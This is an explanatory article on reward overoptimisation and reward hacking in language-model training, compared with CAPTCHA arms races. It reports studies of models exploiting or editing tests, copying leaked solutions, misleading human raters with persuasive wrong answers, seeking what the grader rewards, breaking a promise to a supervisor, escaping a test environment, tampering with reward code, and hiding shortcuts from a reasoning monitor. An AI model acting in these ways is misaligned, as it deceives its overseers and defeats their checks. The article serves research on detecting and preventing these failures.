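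The measure of optimisation was KL divergence, which shows how far the answers had moved from those of the starting policy. It is calculated by sampling many answers from the optimised policy, working out how many times as likely each has become, and averaging the logarithms of these ratios. It is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. The formulas use its square root, d. During reinforcement learning, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps.

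The proxy score kept rising as d increased, but the gold score R rose and then fell, following these curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The gold score R starts at zero for the original policy. The constant α sets how much early optimisation helps, and β sets how quickly that benefit wears off. Each method has its own α and β. For best-of-n, R peaks at α²/(4β) when d = α/(2β), and returns to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, R peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

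Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n. The gold score then peaks at 1 when d is 2, which corresponds to choosing among about 148 answers. Halving β would raise the peak to 2, but reaching it would take about 24 million answers. Larger reward models did have smaller values of β, so developers could optimise against them for longer and get better answers. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

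Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall in quality by itself. If the proxy score were true quality plus unrelated noise, both normally distributed with equal spread, half of every gain in the proxy score would be real, so quality would keep rising. Gao and colleagues think the fall happens mainly because optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones tend to be better, and then give high scores to answers too long to be useful.

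#### Does a larger policy make it worse?

Gao and colleagues also compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less from optimisation because it started with better answers. But it did not overoptimise noticeably more, since its gold score peaked at almost the same distance and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

This seems to contradict Pan and colleagues, but their larger policies could carry out strategies that the smaller ones had not found, such as blocking a junction. The two language models both answered ordinary instructions, and neither had an obvious new way to fool the proxy. Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could. Two model sizes are also too few to reveal a threshold.

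*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same rise and fall in true quality, as judged by GPT-4, for methods that train a policy directly on human comparisons without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted well, but so did a simple quadratic in d, so the results support the general shape of the curves more strongly than the exact equation. The models with less capacity also relied most on simple features such as length, which is further evidence against the idea that larger policies always exploit a reward more.

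Gao and colleagues found that a reward model trained on more comparisons held up better, but they had no clean formula for how much better. That question was still open in September 2026. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) takes it up and describes the Gao study as its closest experimental precedent.

### People judging a trained policy

The gold model could not show what happens when people themselves misjudge an answer, because its score was correct by definition. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested people on tasks with known right answers. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

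In the reading task, a model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Raters had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, raters had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew the programming language, and paid them more for correct judgements. Each group judged a model's answers to 250 questions from before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which version had written them.

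The models stayed at about seven billion parameters throughout, so the experiment tested optimisation rather than a larger policy. One reading model learned from a reward model trained on people's judgements of similar answers, and the other from a reward model trained on general chatbot preferences. The programming model earned a reward when its programs passed their two easiest tests, which imitated how raters checked code.

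Raters approved of the trained models' outputs more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the outputs were hardly more accurate. Much of the extra approval went to wrong answers:

| Task and training reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training | Highest possible likelihood ratio before | Highest possible likelihood ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
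| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 3.4 | 2.1 |

These rates cover the questions that both versions of a model got wrong. The likelihood ratios assume that raters accepted every correct output, so the real ratios were lower. With the first reading reward, raters misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's answers overall, which is worse than random guessing.

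The raters used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become careless. A few gullible people cannot account for the result either, because error rates rose for 71% to 90% of the raters, depending on the task and reward.

The outputs had become harder to check. Before training, arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, the arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing. Wrong programs became harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests, and the programs often passed all three to five of those tests. In one example, a program that passed every test its rater wrote passed only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%,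 but raters usually needed only one test to show that such a program was wrong.

As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. These models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled people far less often, so the fault lay in the imperfect reward and not in reinforcement learning itself. The models are small by 2026 standards, and the raters worked under tight time limits, so the exact rates would differ elsewhere. Still, the experiment shows that human judgement can become much less useful even when the people and the size of the policy stay the same.

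### Passing tests without solving the task

Developers often train coding models on automated tests, which aren't affected by fatigue or persuasive arguments. But a test checks only particular results, and a policy may produce those without completing the task.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often models exploit tests. It changes the tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the instructions, so that no honest solution can pass. For example, a model might be told to write a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires the function to treat 7 as not prime. The model is also told to put the specification first, so if it passes, for instance by adding an exception for 7, that counts as an exploit.

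GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of impossible tasks built from real software projects, but only 2.9% of a set of short programming puzzles with the same kind of altered test. Across the eight models in the study, the more capable ones generally exploited the tests more. The newer Claude models were an exception, exploiting them less than the older and weaker Claude Sonnet 3.7.

Instructions also made a large difference. On puzzles with two contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed more than 85% of the time when the prompt only asked for a function that met the specification. When the prompt told it to stop and report a faulty test, its pass rate fell to 1%. OpenAI's o3 started at a similar rate but fell only to 33%. The rate of exploitation therefore depends partly on the prompt and the task, so a single figure is a poor measure of a model in general.

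*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted four types of exploit in 21 text games and found that a model's behaviour in one setting did not predict its behaviour in another. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best overall. They won often without cheating and rarely used the exploits, so being better at a task does not necessarily lead a model to cheat more.

Another approach is to show the policy some tests and hide others. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) contains 30 large programming tasks, the most ambitious of which is building an operating-system kernel. The visible tests checked features one at a time, and the hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. Every leading agent did almost perfectly on the visible tests, but smaller models had larger gaps between their visible and hidden results.

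This result may mean that weaker models exploit tests more, but weaker programming skill could also produce features that fail in combination, without any attempt to exploit the tests. Khalifa and colleagues likewise note that in their coding experiments, passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones does not by itself prove reward hacking. They recommend measuring exploits as a share of passing solutions, because a model that fails every test would otherwise appear never to exploit them.

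#### Rates across model generations

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed comparison of recent models, examined 3,810 passing attempts on five benchmarks at the data company Scale AI. AI judges read the record of each attempt and called it a violation only if they found a specific exploit, evidence that the agent had chosen it knowingly, and a connection between the exploit and the grade.

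The largest changes were on SWE-bench Pro, where an agent must fix or extend real software. In many tasks, the project's stored history still contained the official solution, which an agent could copy.

| Model | Passed tasks with a violation |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 of 49 (24%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36 of 49 (73%) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4 of 36 (11%) |
| GPT-5.1 | 2 of 104 (2%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71 of 104 (68%) |
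| GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 96 (0%) |

Exploitation rose steeply and then fell steeply, so it does not simply track capability. Differences in the tasks compared do not explain the fall, because Fable 5 had violations on 24 (67%) of the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed.

Luo and colleagues do not attribute the fall to better alignment, because they did not give every model the same access to project histories or the internet. The newest models may have had fewer chances to cheat, and differences in access may also have affected the earlier rise. The rates also depend on the number of attempts, because a task counted as a violation if any of a model's passing attempts used an exploit. On another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, the rates were much lower. GPT-6 Astra again had no violations, down from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while Fable 5.1's rate was 3%, up from 1.5% for Fable 5.

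The AI judges seem reasonably reliable, though the check was small. Two of the researchers sorted the same 39 attempts into three categories and agreed on 31. The judges gave the same label in all 31 cases.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, also found this weakness in GPT-5.6 Sol. It detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, which made it difficult to say how capable the model was. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR does not consider its test reliable at the higher figure.

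A low rate of successful exploits may also hide many failed attempts. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested leading coding models where the answer could not leak. Nearly all of them still searched for it, mostly on the hardest problems, looking first in the project's history, then in its underlying storage, and then in the rest of the file system. Gui argues that the models learned this habit in training environments that did leak answers, and that it is not a sign of intelligence. That would explain why they searched even where they could not succeed. But the models could also have reasoned their way to cheating when honest work failed, which would explain why they searched mostly on the hardest problems.

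If Gui is right, exploitation depends heavily on what training has rewarded, which would help explain how a stronger model can cheat less than its predecessor. Comparisons between generations cannot show whether this is true, because model size, training environments and the amount of reinforcement learning all change together.

### Policies that respond to what the grader wants

A policy can exploit a test out of habit, without representing how it is scored. It can also learn to work out what the grader (the scoring procedure) will reward and act on that, a tendency that Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking policy behaves identically to one whose goal is to help the user whenever the grader rewards helpful behaviour.

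The researchers, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by giving models false beliefs. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented articles, memos and similar documents. One copy read that the grader preferred a certain programming style and users preferred the opposite. The other read the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is the difference in how often the copies used the style:

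gap = (rate when the grader prefers the style) − (rate when the grader prefers the opposite)

A positive gap means that the model followed the grader's preference, and a negative gap means that it followed the users'. Stating both preferences matters because a model given only the grader's might adopt the style after inferring that users wanted it too.

The team applied this method to several stages of a reinforcement-learning run for o3 that included no safety training. The model's tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, increased as the run went on. Its choices between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less, so it had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

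The effect extended to honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. The documents told one copy that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and told the other copy the reverse:

| Stage of training | Broke promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap |
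|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. It could therefore have appeared more honest on an ordinary honesty test if it had recognised what was being graded.

There is good evidence that the method measures what it is meant to. In a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to cheat on tests, the gap on one programming style was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original model. The o3 results apply to unfinished versions of one model on a limited set of tasks, and the invented documents may have had side effects. The results also do not separate the effect of optimisation from that of capability. The training that put later versions under more optimisation also made them more capable, and a more capable model may be better at working out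 what a grader will reward.

### The developer's side

A developer can respond to exploits by finding and repairing flawed tests, but the repairs may not keep up. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, reports that in the spring the company was creating training environments, each a set of tasks with its own scoring, faster than it could check them. Exploits and faulty set-ups were "outpacing our ability to filter or fix them". In a later post that refers to this one, Anthropic said that reducing reward hacking "becomes harder as models advance".

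A review in April flagged more than 10% of the environments in the company's main training mix for problems including exploits, broken tasks and configuration errors. In some cases, automated monitors had found a flaw, but human reviewers dismissed the warning as a false alarm. Two months earlier, staff had noticed a model in training addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model also piled up disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty.

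This account is first-hand, but it does not isolate the effect of capability. The number of environments was growing as the models improved, so Anthropic might have fallen behind even if its models had stayed the same. The August post also gives no exploit rates for successive models, and Scale AI's counts show that such rates can fall.

Anthropic's own experiment gives clearer evidence about training. The company trained a large model on 80 real environments that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found to be exploitable. The resulting model pursued high scores even at the risk of harm. In simulations it broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with the code that set its own reward. The same model misbehaved less before this training, so the difference came from what the flawed environments had rewarded.

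## Updating the reward source during training

Anthropic found many of its flawed environments while its models were still in training, so it could repair them and continue training. Retraining, replacing or extending a reward source during training is called a *refresh*. It is similar to a website redesigning its CAPTCHAs, except that the developer can read everything the policy has produced before deciding what to change.

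### The steps of a refresh

If the reward source is a reward model, the developer repeats five steps:

1. Train the policy against the current reward model for a limited time.
2. Sample new answers from the policy.
3. Have people, or another trusted judge, compare those answers.
4. Retrain the reward model on the old and new comparisons together.
5. Continue training the policy against the new reward model.

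The third step supplies new information that the old reward model cannot, because the old model's scores contain the mistakes the developer wants to find.

Suppose a reward model learned from 100,000 comparisons, in which people preferred answers with one disclaimer to answers with none, and two disclaimers to one. Only one answer in a million had ten disclaimers, so the 200,000 answers people compared probably included none with ten. The reward model extends the pattern and gives ten disclaimers a very high score. This mistake does no harm while such answers are rare, but training makes high-scoring answers common. Once 30% of the policy's answers have ten disclaimers, 1,000 new comparisons will include about 600 such answers. People can then mark them as worse, and the retrained reward model will lower their score.

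With a fixed reward model, the policy would keep adding disclaimers, and true quality would rise and then fall, as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Updating the reward model corrects this mistake, but the new model will have others, which the policy may learn to exploit next.

### Early evidence

Developers have updated the reward source during training since the first large experiments with learning from human preferences. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained policies to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People watched pairs of short video clips and chose the better behaviour in each pair. A reward predictor learned from their choices, and the policy trained on its scores. As the policy changed, people judged new clips, and the predictor learned from those judgments too.

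The researchers also tried collecting every comparison at the start. In this test a program made the choices using the true reward, so human error could not affect the result. The policies did poorly because the predictor had captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long, repetitive rallies. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to give feedback throughout training.

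Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to a chat assistant at Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They updated their reward models and policies roughly once a week. Crowdworkers talked to the latest policies and chose the better of two replies, and the researchers added these choices to the earlier data. The early data had few very good replies, so the reward model was least reliable at the high scores the researchers were training the policies to reach. The newer policies produced more replies in that range.

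A larger dataset could have explained the improvement, so Bai and colleagues compared two datasets of equal size. One had only replies from early models, while the other also included replies from later ones. Crowdworkers preferred the policy trained with the mixed data. But the company needed new human judgements for as long as training continued.

### Experiments with reward models since 2025

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) examined overoptimisation over several rounds of RLHF. It used AlpacaFarm, a benchmark with simulated human feedback, so the researchers could compare each reward model with the preferences it was meant to learn. Overoptimisation tended to decrease from round to round as the reward models came closer to those preferences, but the gains in quality also became smaller.

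The results depended on which policy each round started from. Restarting from the original policy was reliable but limited how far training could go. Policies that started from a later point often failed to recover if they had overoptimised early on. Correcting a reward model therefore does not necessarily correct a policy that was already trained on the reward model's errors.

A developer can also look for a reward model's mistakes before the policy finds them. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) trained a separate policy to produce poor, unusual answers that a reward model would score highly, then added these answers to the reward model's training data as examples of bad work. Policies could then train more stably against the improved reward model and get better results. The method found weaknesses even in a reward model with 340 billion parameters.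 It requires extra training for the attacking policy, which may miss exploits that the main policy later finds.

### Repairing test environments

When tests provide the reward, updating the reward source means fixing the tests and the software around them. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system that ran them. The teams responsible for each environment used the time to test and repair it. Every repaired environment had to pass a new review before the company could use it in another training run.

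In February, Anthropic noticed a large model writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and piling up disclaimers. To undo what the model had already learned, Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a version from before the behaviour appeared, changed the environments and resumed from there. This avoided the problem that Wolf and colleagues found with policies that continued training after overoptimising.

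Experiments that used imitation learning rather than reinforcement learning suggest that developers should replace flawed training examples with good ones instead of just removing them. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied models that learn by imitating another model's answers. Filtering out answers that showed an unwanted trait often failed to remove the trait. For two traits, confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test, they found small sets of prompts that did not help when dropped but did help when a different model answered them.

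The benefit of repairing environments is harder to measure than the effort it takes. Anthropic suspects that its repairs prevented more serious incidents, but it has not compared full training runs with and without them. Its experiment with 80 exploitable environments shows what can happen when a model trains on many bad environments, and the effects may be much worse than those of leaving a few in a large mix.

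Models also differ in how readily they learn to exploit a flaw. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tested four games with deliberate loopholes, including one that let the model tamper with its reward, and found that models often learned to use them. For *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI researchers built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, but had more trouble than they expected getting models to learn the exploits through reinforcement learning. They suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to generalize exploits from one problem to another. In their imitation experiments, GPT-OSS models generalized much more readily.

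### How quickly an exploit can spread

The right interval between refreshes depends on how fast an exploit spreads. Several groups have borrowed mathematics from population biology to predict this. In biology, the Price equation relates the change in a trait's average level to the covariance between the trait and reproductive success. In reinforcement learning, reward takes the place of reproductive success. If a share p of answers has a trait, and those answers earn d more reward on average than the others, the covariance is

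p(1 − p)d

Training cannot spread a trait that no answer has, because there is nothing to reinforce. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) confirmed this with a very small policy that chose from a fixed list of actions and was rewarded for their quality. Traits that tended to accompany high quality spread even though they did not affect the reward, and traits that accompanied low quality declined. An exploit can therefore spread because the answers containing it are good in other ways, and a harmless habit can spread because it appears alongside an exploit.

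The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a similar formula to predict how behaviours will change in reinforcement learning. Let π be the share of attempts that show a behaviour and L the natural logarithm of its odds, π / (1 − π). The approximate rate of change is

dL/dt ≈ 2κηg × π(1 − π)

Here g is the behaviour's reward advantage, in standard deviations, and κη is a constant for the training method. The report estimated the constant from one run and found that a behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning helped predict its later course, but that frequency and reward advantage together predicted it more accurately.

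If g stays constant, this formula implies that an exploit spreads slowly at first and then quickly. Going from 1% of attempts to 10% takes about 3.6 times as long as going from 10% to 90%. A developer who waits until an exploit is common may therefore have little time to respond.

Sampling more outputs gives an earlier warning of an exploit, but only if the judge recognises it. If 1% of outputs contain an exploit, a random sample of 100 will include at least one such output 63% of the time, and a sample of 300 will 95% of the time.

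### When the judge cannot recognise the exploit

Refreshing the reward model can do harm if the judge prefers the exploit, because the new comparisons teach the model to reward the exploit more strongly. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, raters accepted most of the wrong answers from models trained on the reading task, so retraining on the raters' judgements would have reinforced the misleading arguments.

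AI judges could supply far more judgements than people, but they do poorly on some work that no test can check. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps only judgements that the researchers were strongly confident in, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points.

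On the resulting 92 pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preference 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree 77% of the time. Each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both among the strongest models on practical tasks, scored near chance. Almost all the models were within two standard deviations of chance, and 92 pairs are too few to rank them reliably.

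In a refresh, the gap between 60% and 77% determines how informative each new label is. A judge who is right 60% of the time prefers the better proposal 1.5 times as often as the worse one. At 77%, the ratio is 3.3. If errors were independent, a majority vote of nine judgements at 77% would be right more than 95% of the time. At 60%, it would take about 65 judgements. Asking the same AI model 65 times would not achieve this, because it would tend to repeat its mistakes.

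TASTE is a deliberately hard case, and several details suggest that judges can improve. Discussion and the confidence filter together raised estimated agreement among the researchers from 53% to 68%, before the filter for large score differences was applied. Some disagreements arose because one person had misread a proposal. On 74 pairs of proposals that answered different research questions, Fable 5 was right 69% of the time. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models comparing proposals for the same question focus too much on how well each one fits the question.

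Many exploits are also easier to judge than a research proposal. Once someone points out that a program copied its answer from a project's history, a judge can check the record of what the program did. One person or tool can find suspicious cases and another can judge them, and the judge can spend much longer on each case in a small sample than if every output needed review. Persuasive errors are still hard to judge in work that nobody can check independently. For such work, a developer may learn more by making the task checkable than by collecting more opinions.

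### Penalties that teach concealment

A developer with a working exploit detector could add it to the reward and penalise whatever it finds. But a policy can avoid the penalty either by giving up the exploit or by hiding it. If the detector reads the policy's written reasoning, leaving the exploit out of that reasoning may be easier than giving it up.

Google saw this happen by accident. In one training run, it unintentionally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results, in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*:

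| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mentioning them | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

A developer who read only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement, although the solutions were getting worse. If the number of shortcuts rose in line with the signs of them, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. Most of the 61% fall must therefore have come from the model discussing shortcuts less often or in fewer words, rather than from it no longer mentioning most of them.

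A comparison run suggests that the penalty caused the change. After Google stopped applying this pressure to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant throughout training. The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

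Even a company that intends to keep reasoning out of the reward must take care to do so. Anthropic found that several configuration errors had caused some of its runs to train on a model's reasoning. It added technical safeguards when it rebuilt its environments in April.

A better use for a detector is to find environments that need repair. If it shows that a policy is copying a leaked answer, the developer can remove the leak and return to an earlier version of the policy. With the leak gone, the policy has no copying to hide. Anthropic also modified a monitor for its riskier environments to avoid giving models a reason to evade it, but the company does not explain how.

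This approach still puts some pressure on the policy, because developers will tend to keep versions that do not trigger alarms. But the pressure is much weaker than if the detector were part of the reward and influenced every update. When a developer picks the version with the fewest alarms from eight saved ones, the detector influences only that choice.

### Varied training and reward-seeking

Updating the reward source changes what earns reward, which can make a particular exploit useless. But a policy that works out what currently earns reward can adapt to each update. Updates might therefore favour the reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues measured in o3. This is an inference from recent theory, and no experiment has tested it directly.

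The theory comes from Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations. The paper introduces *trait selection decomposition*, a mathematical framework that separates and measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several reinforcement-learning methods and models. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking.

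As a simplified example, suppose a policy has two strategies, a habit that earns reward in only one environment and a reward-seeking strategy that earns it everywhere, and the habit starts out 100 times as common. If training takes place only in that environment, both strategies grow at the same rate and the habit stays 100 times as common.

If the same amount of training is spread over ten environments, the habit earns reward in only a tenth of it, while the reward-seeking strategy earns reward throughout. Growth compounds, so if the full run multiplies the strategy's frequency relative to unrewarded behaviour by 22,000, a tenth of the run multiplies the habit's by only about 2.7. The reward-seeking strategy ends up about 80 times as common as the habit.

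The example assumes that what the policy learns about reward-seeking in one environment transfers fully to the others. If none of it transfers, variety gives reward-seeking no advantage. In an earlier toy model from *Physics of RL*, enough variety could make reward-seeking dominate even when it was very rare at first. The rarer it was, the more variety it needed, and the relationship was roughly linear on a log-log plot.

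*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the o3 study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The attempt did not find the effect. This was a small course project on a different model, so it does not overturn the original result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks does not always produce reward-seeking.

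Variety also favours other motives that earn reward across many environments, including a general wish to do what the user intends. That wish earns less reward than reward-seeking mainly in environments where the reward doesn't match what the user wants, so fixing those environments reduces the advantage of reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls it "far from certain" that motives of this kind will arise. It points to *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that an exploit is acceptable in that setting. The model can then use the exploit without learning to disregard its instructions, so a well-intentioned policy loses less reward relative to a reward-seeking one.

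Even a policy that seeks reward may behave well while the reward source is good. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking for this reason. For example, a model might consider writing code that only satisfies the tests, decide that a grader would probably catch it, and do the work properly. The developer gets good work in this case, but might not when the model expects no grader to notice the shortcut.

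### Checks that never affect the reward

A developer can test for hidden exploits and reward-seeking with *held-out checks*, which are tasks, judges or detectors whose results never enter the reward. Training cannot adapt the policy to these checks directly, so if the reward rises while the held-out score stays flat or falls, the policy may be overoptimised.

The checks have to differ from training in ways that can expose a wrongly learned goal. Højmark and colleagues recall a game-playing program that earned a reward for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Testing it on more levels like these would not have revealed the problem, but moving the coin in a single level could have.

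In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used several such checks on AI agents doing alignment research. Each agent tried to reduce one failure in a target model, such as deception, by proposing a training method, running it for about 30 minutes and improving its scores on public benchmarks for safety. A method could have raised those scores without making the model safer, so the researchers tested the best methods on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, in longer audit conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The improvements carried over to all three. This is good evidence that the agents had done more than exploit their benchmarks, though only for failures that existing tests can measure.

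A held-out check gradually loses its independence if developers use it to choose between policies. Suppose 20 versions of a policy all use exploits on 10% of tasks, and a developer tests each on its own random sample of 100 tasks. Chance alone will make the best-scoring version appear to use exploits on only about 4% or 5%. Retesting that version on new tasks would give a rate closer to the true 10%. Developers therefore need some checks that they use only rarely, and new ones to replace those that have influenced many decisions.

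A reward-seeking policy is harder to check, because it may behave well on any task that looks like a test. The late version of o3, for instance, might have looked honest even on a test the developer had never used for training. A useful check has to vary what the policy believes about the grader, as Højmark and colleagues did, or observe the policy in ordinary use, where nothing suggests a test.

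## Where the comparison with CAPTCHAs holds and where it fails

CAPTCHA designers and AI developers have both watched solvers learn to pass their tests, and both have responded by changing what they test. This table compares the main cases:

| Case | What the test checked | What defeated or weakened it | What defenders added or used instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | Reading bent and crowded letters | Programs that learned to find and recognise letters | Photograph puzzles |
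| Photograph puzzles | Recognising objects | General image-recognition models | Risk scores |
| Puzzles of any kind | A human answer | Solving services | Text-message checks and risk scores |
| Risk scores | Browser, account and behaviour | Trained agents and established accounts | Signatures and device tokens |
| Multi-step puzzles | Reasoning and precise actions | Web agents, especially after practice on generated puzzles | New puzzle families and checks on actions |
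| Device and identity checks | A genuine device or an enrolled person | Agents on users' own devices, and lent or rented credentials | Limits on tokens and credentials |
| Raters and reward models | Whether people would prefer an answer | Persuasive mistakes and answers unlike the training examples | New comparisons of current outputs |
| Automated tests | Whether an output passes a set of checks | Special cases, leaked solutions and edited tests | Repaired environments and hidden tests |

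### A fixed test becomes a target

Spam filters went through the same cycle as CAPTCHAs. Filters learned to recognise the text of spam emails, so in 2005 spammers began putting the text inside images, according to *Wild Patterns* (2017). Defenders who respond only to attacks they have already seen remain vulnerable to new ones. They can instead look for weaknesses before an attacker does, as Bukharin and colleagues did when they trained a separate policy to fool their reward model.

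Automated tests lead to the same kind of adaptation. Zhao and colleagues had one agent write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The agent wrote 2,900 lines that looked up the known test inputs in a table.

Keeping a test secret offers limited protection. Agents learned to raise their reCAPTCHA v3 scores even though the scoring method was secret. Training a policy likewise requires only a record of which outputs scored well, without any explanation of why.

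A website can hide the score, limit the number of attempts or block a suspicious address, but a developer cannot withhold the reward, because the policy learns from it. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, therefore describes how, whenever the overseer supplies the reward, exploiting the overseer is part of the training objective.

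*Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) points out another imbalance: a policy can receive as many scores as the developer is willing to compute, but a reward model learns about true quality from a limited supply of human judgements. Each judgement may teach the reward model more than each score teaches the policy, which would offset some of the difference.

### Stricter tests reject honest work

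When designers crowded the letters in text puzzles more tightly, they shut out people as well as programs. Ousat and colleagues say the move to background scoring happened largely because puzzles burden people and drive customers away.

A strict reward source can reject good work too. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) examined an agent that repairs real software and an AI judge that scores its repairs. With one attempt per problem, the agent solved 32.5% of problems when it submitted every repair, but 25.1% when it submitted only those the judge scored at 0.5 or higher, because the judge rejected some correct repairs. A strict threshold became useful once the agent had several attempts to choose from.

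Developers can easily mistake wrong rejections for failures by the model. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in the checks of a programming benchmark. Twenty-four rejected correct work and two accepted incorrect work. The researchers had initially blamed the model in all but one case.

Wrongly rejecting an honest solution during training does more damage than losing one good answer, because the solution earns no reward and any exploit that passes the same check gains an advantage over it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* warns that a check that keeps failing the policy for new reasons may also teach it bad habits, such as adding unnecessary safeguards to every program.

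### A policy can earn its reward honestly

Whenever a program passes a CAPTCHA, the test has failed, but a policy that earns more reward may be doing better work. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) draws a similar distinction for people who respond to a scoring rule, between *improvement*, which changes the quality that the score stands for, and *gaming*, which changes only the score.

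Suppose a share h of a policy's outputs are sound and earn the reward, and a share x are exploits that earn it. The rest earn nothing. The share of rewarded outputs that are sound is then h / (h + x):

| Policy | Sound and rewarded (h) | Exploits rewarded (x) | Share of rewarded outputs that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker policy | 0.30 | 0.01 | 97% |
| Stronger policy, much better at the task | 0.80 | 0.02 | 98% |
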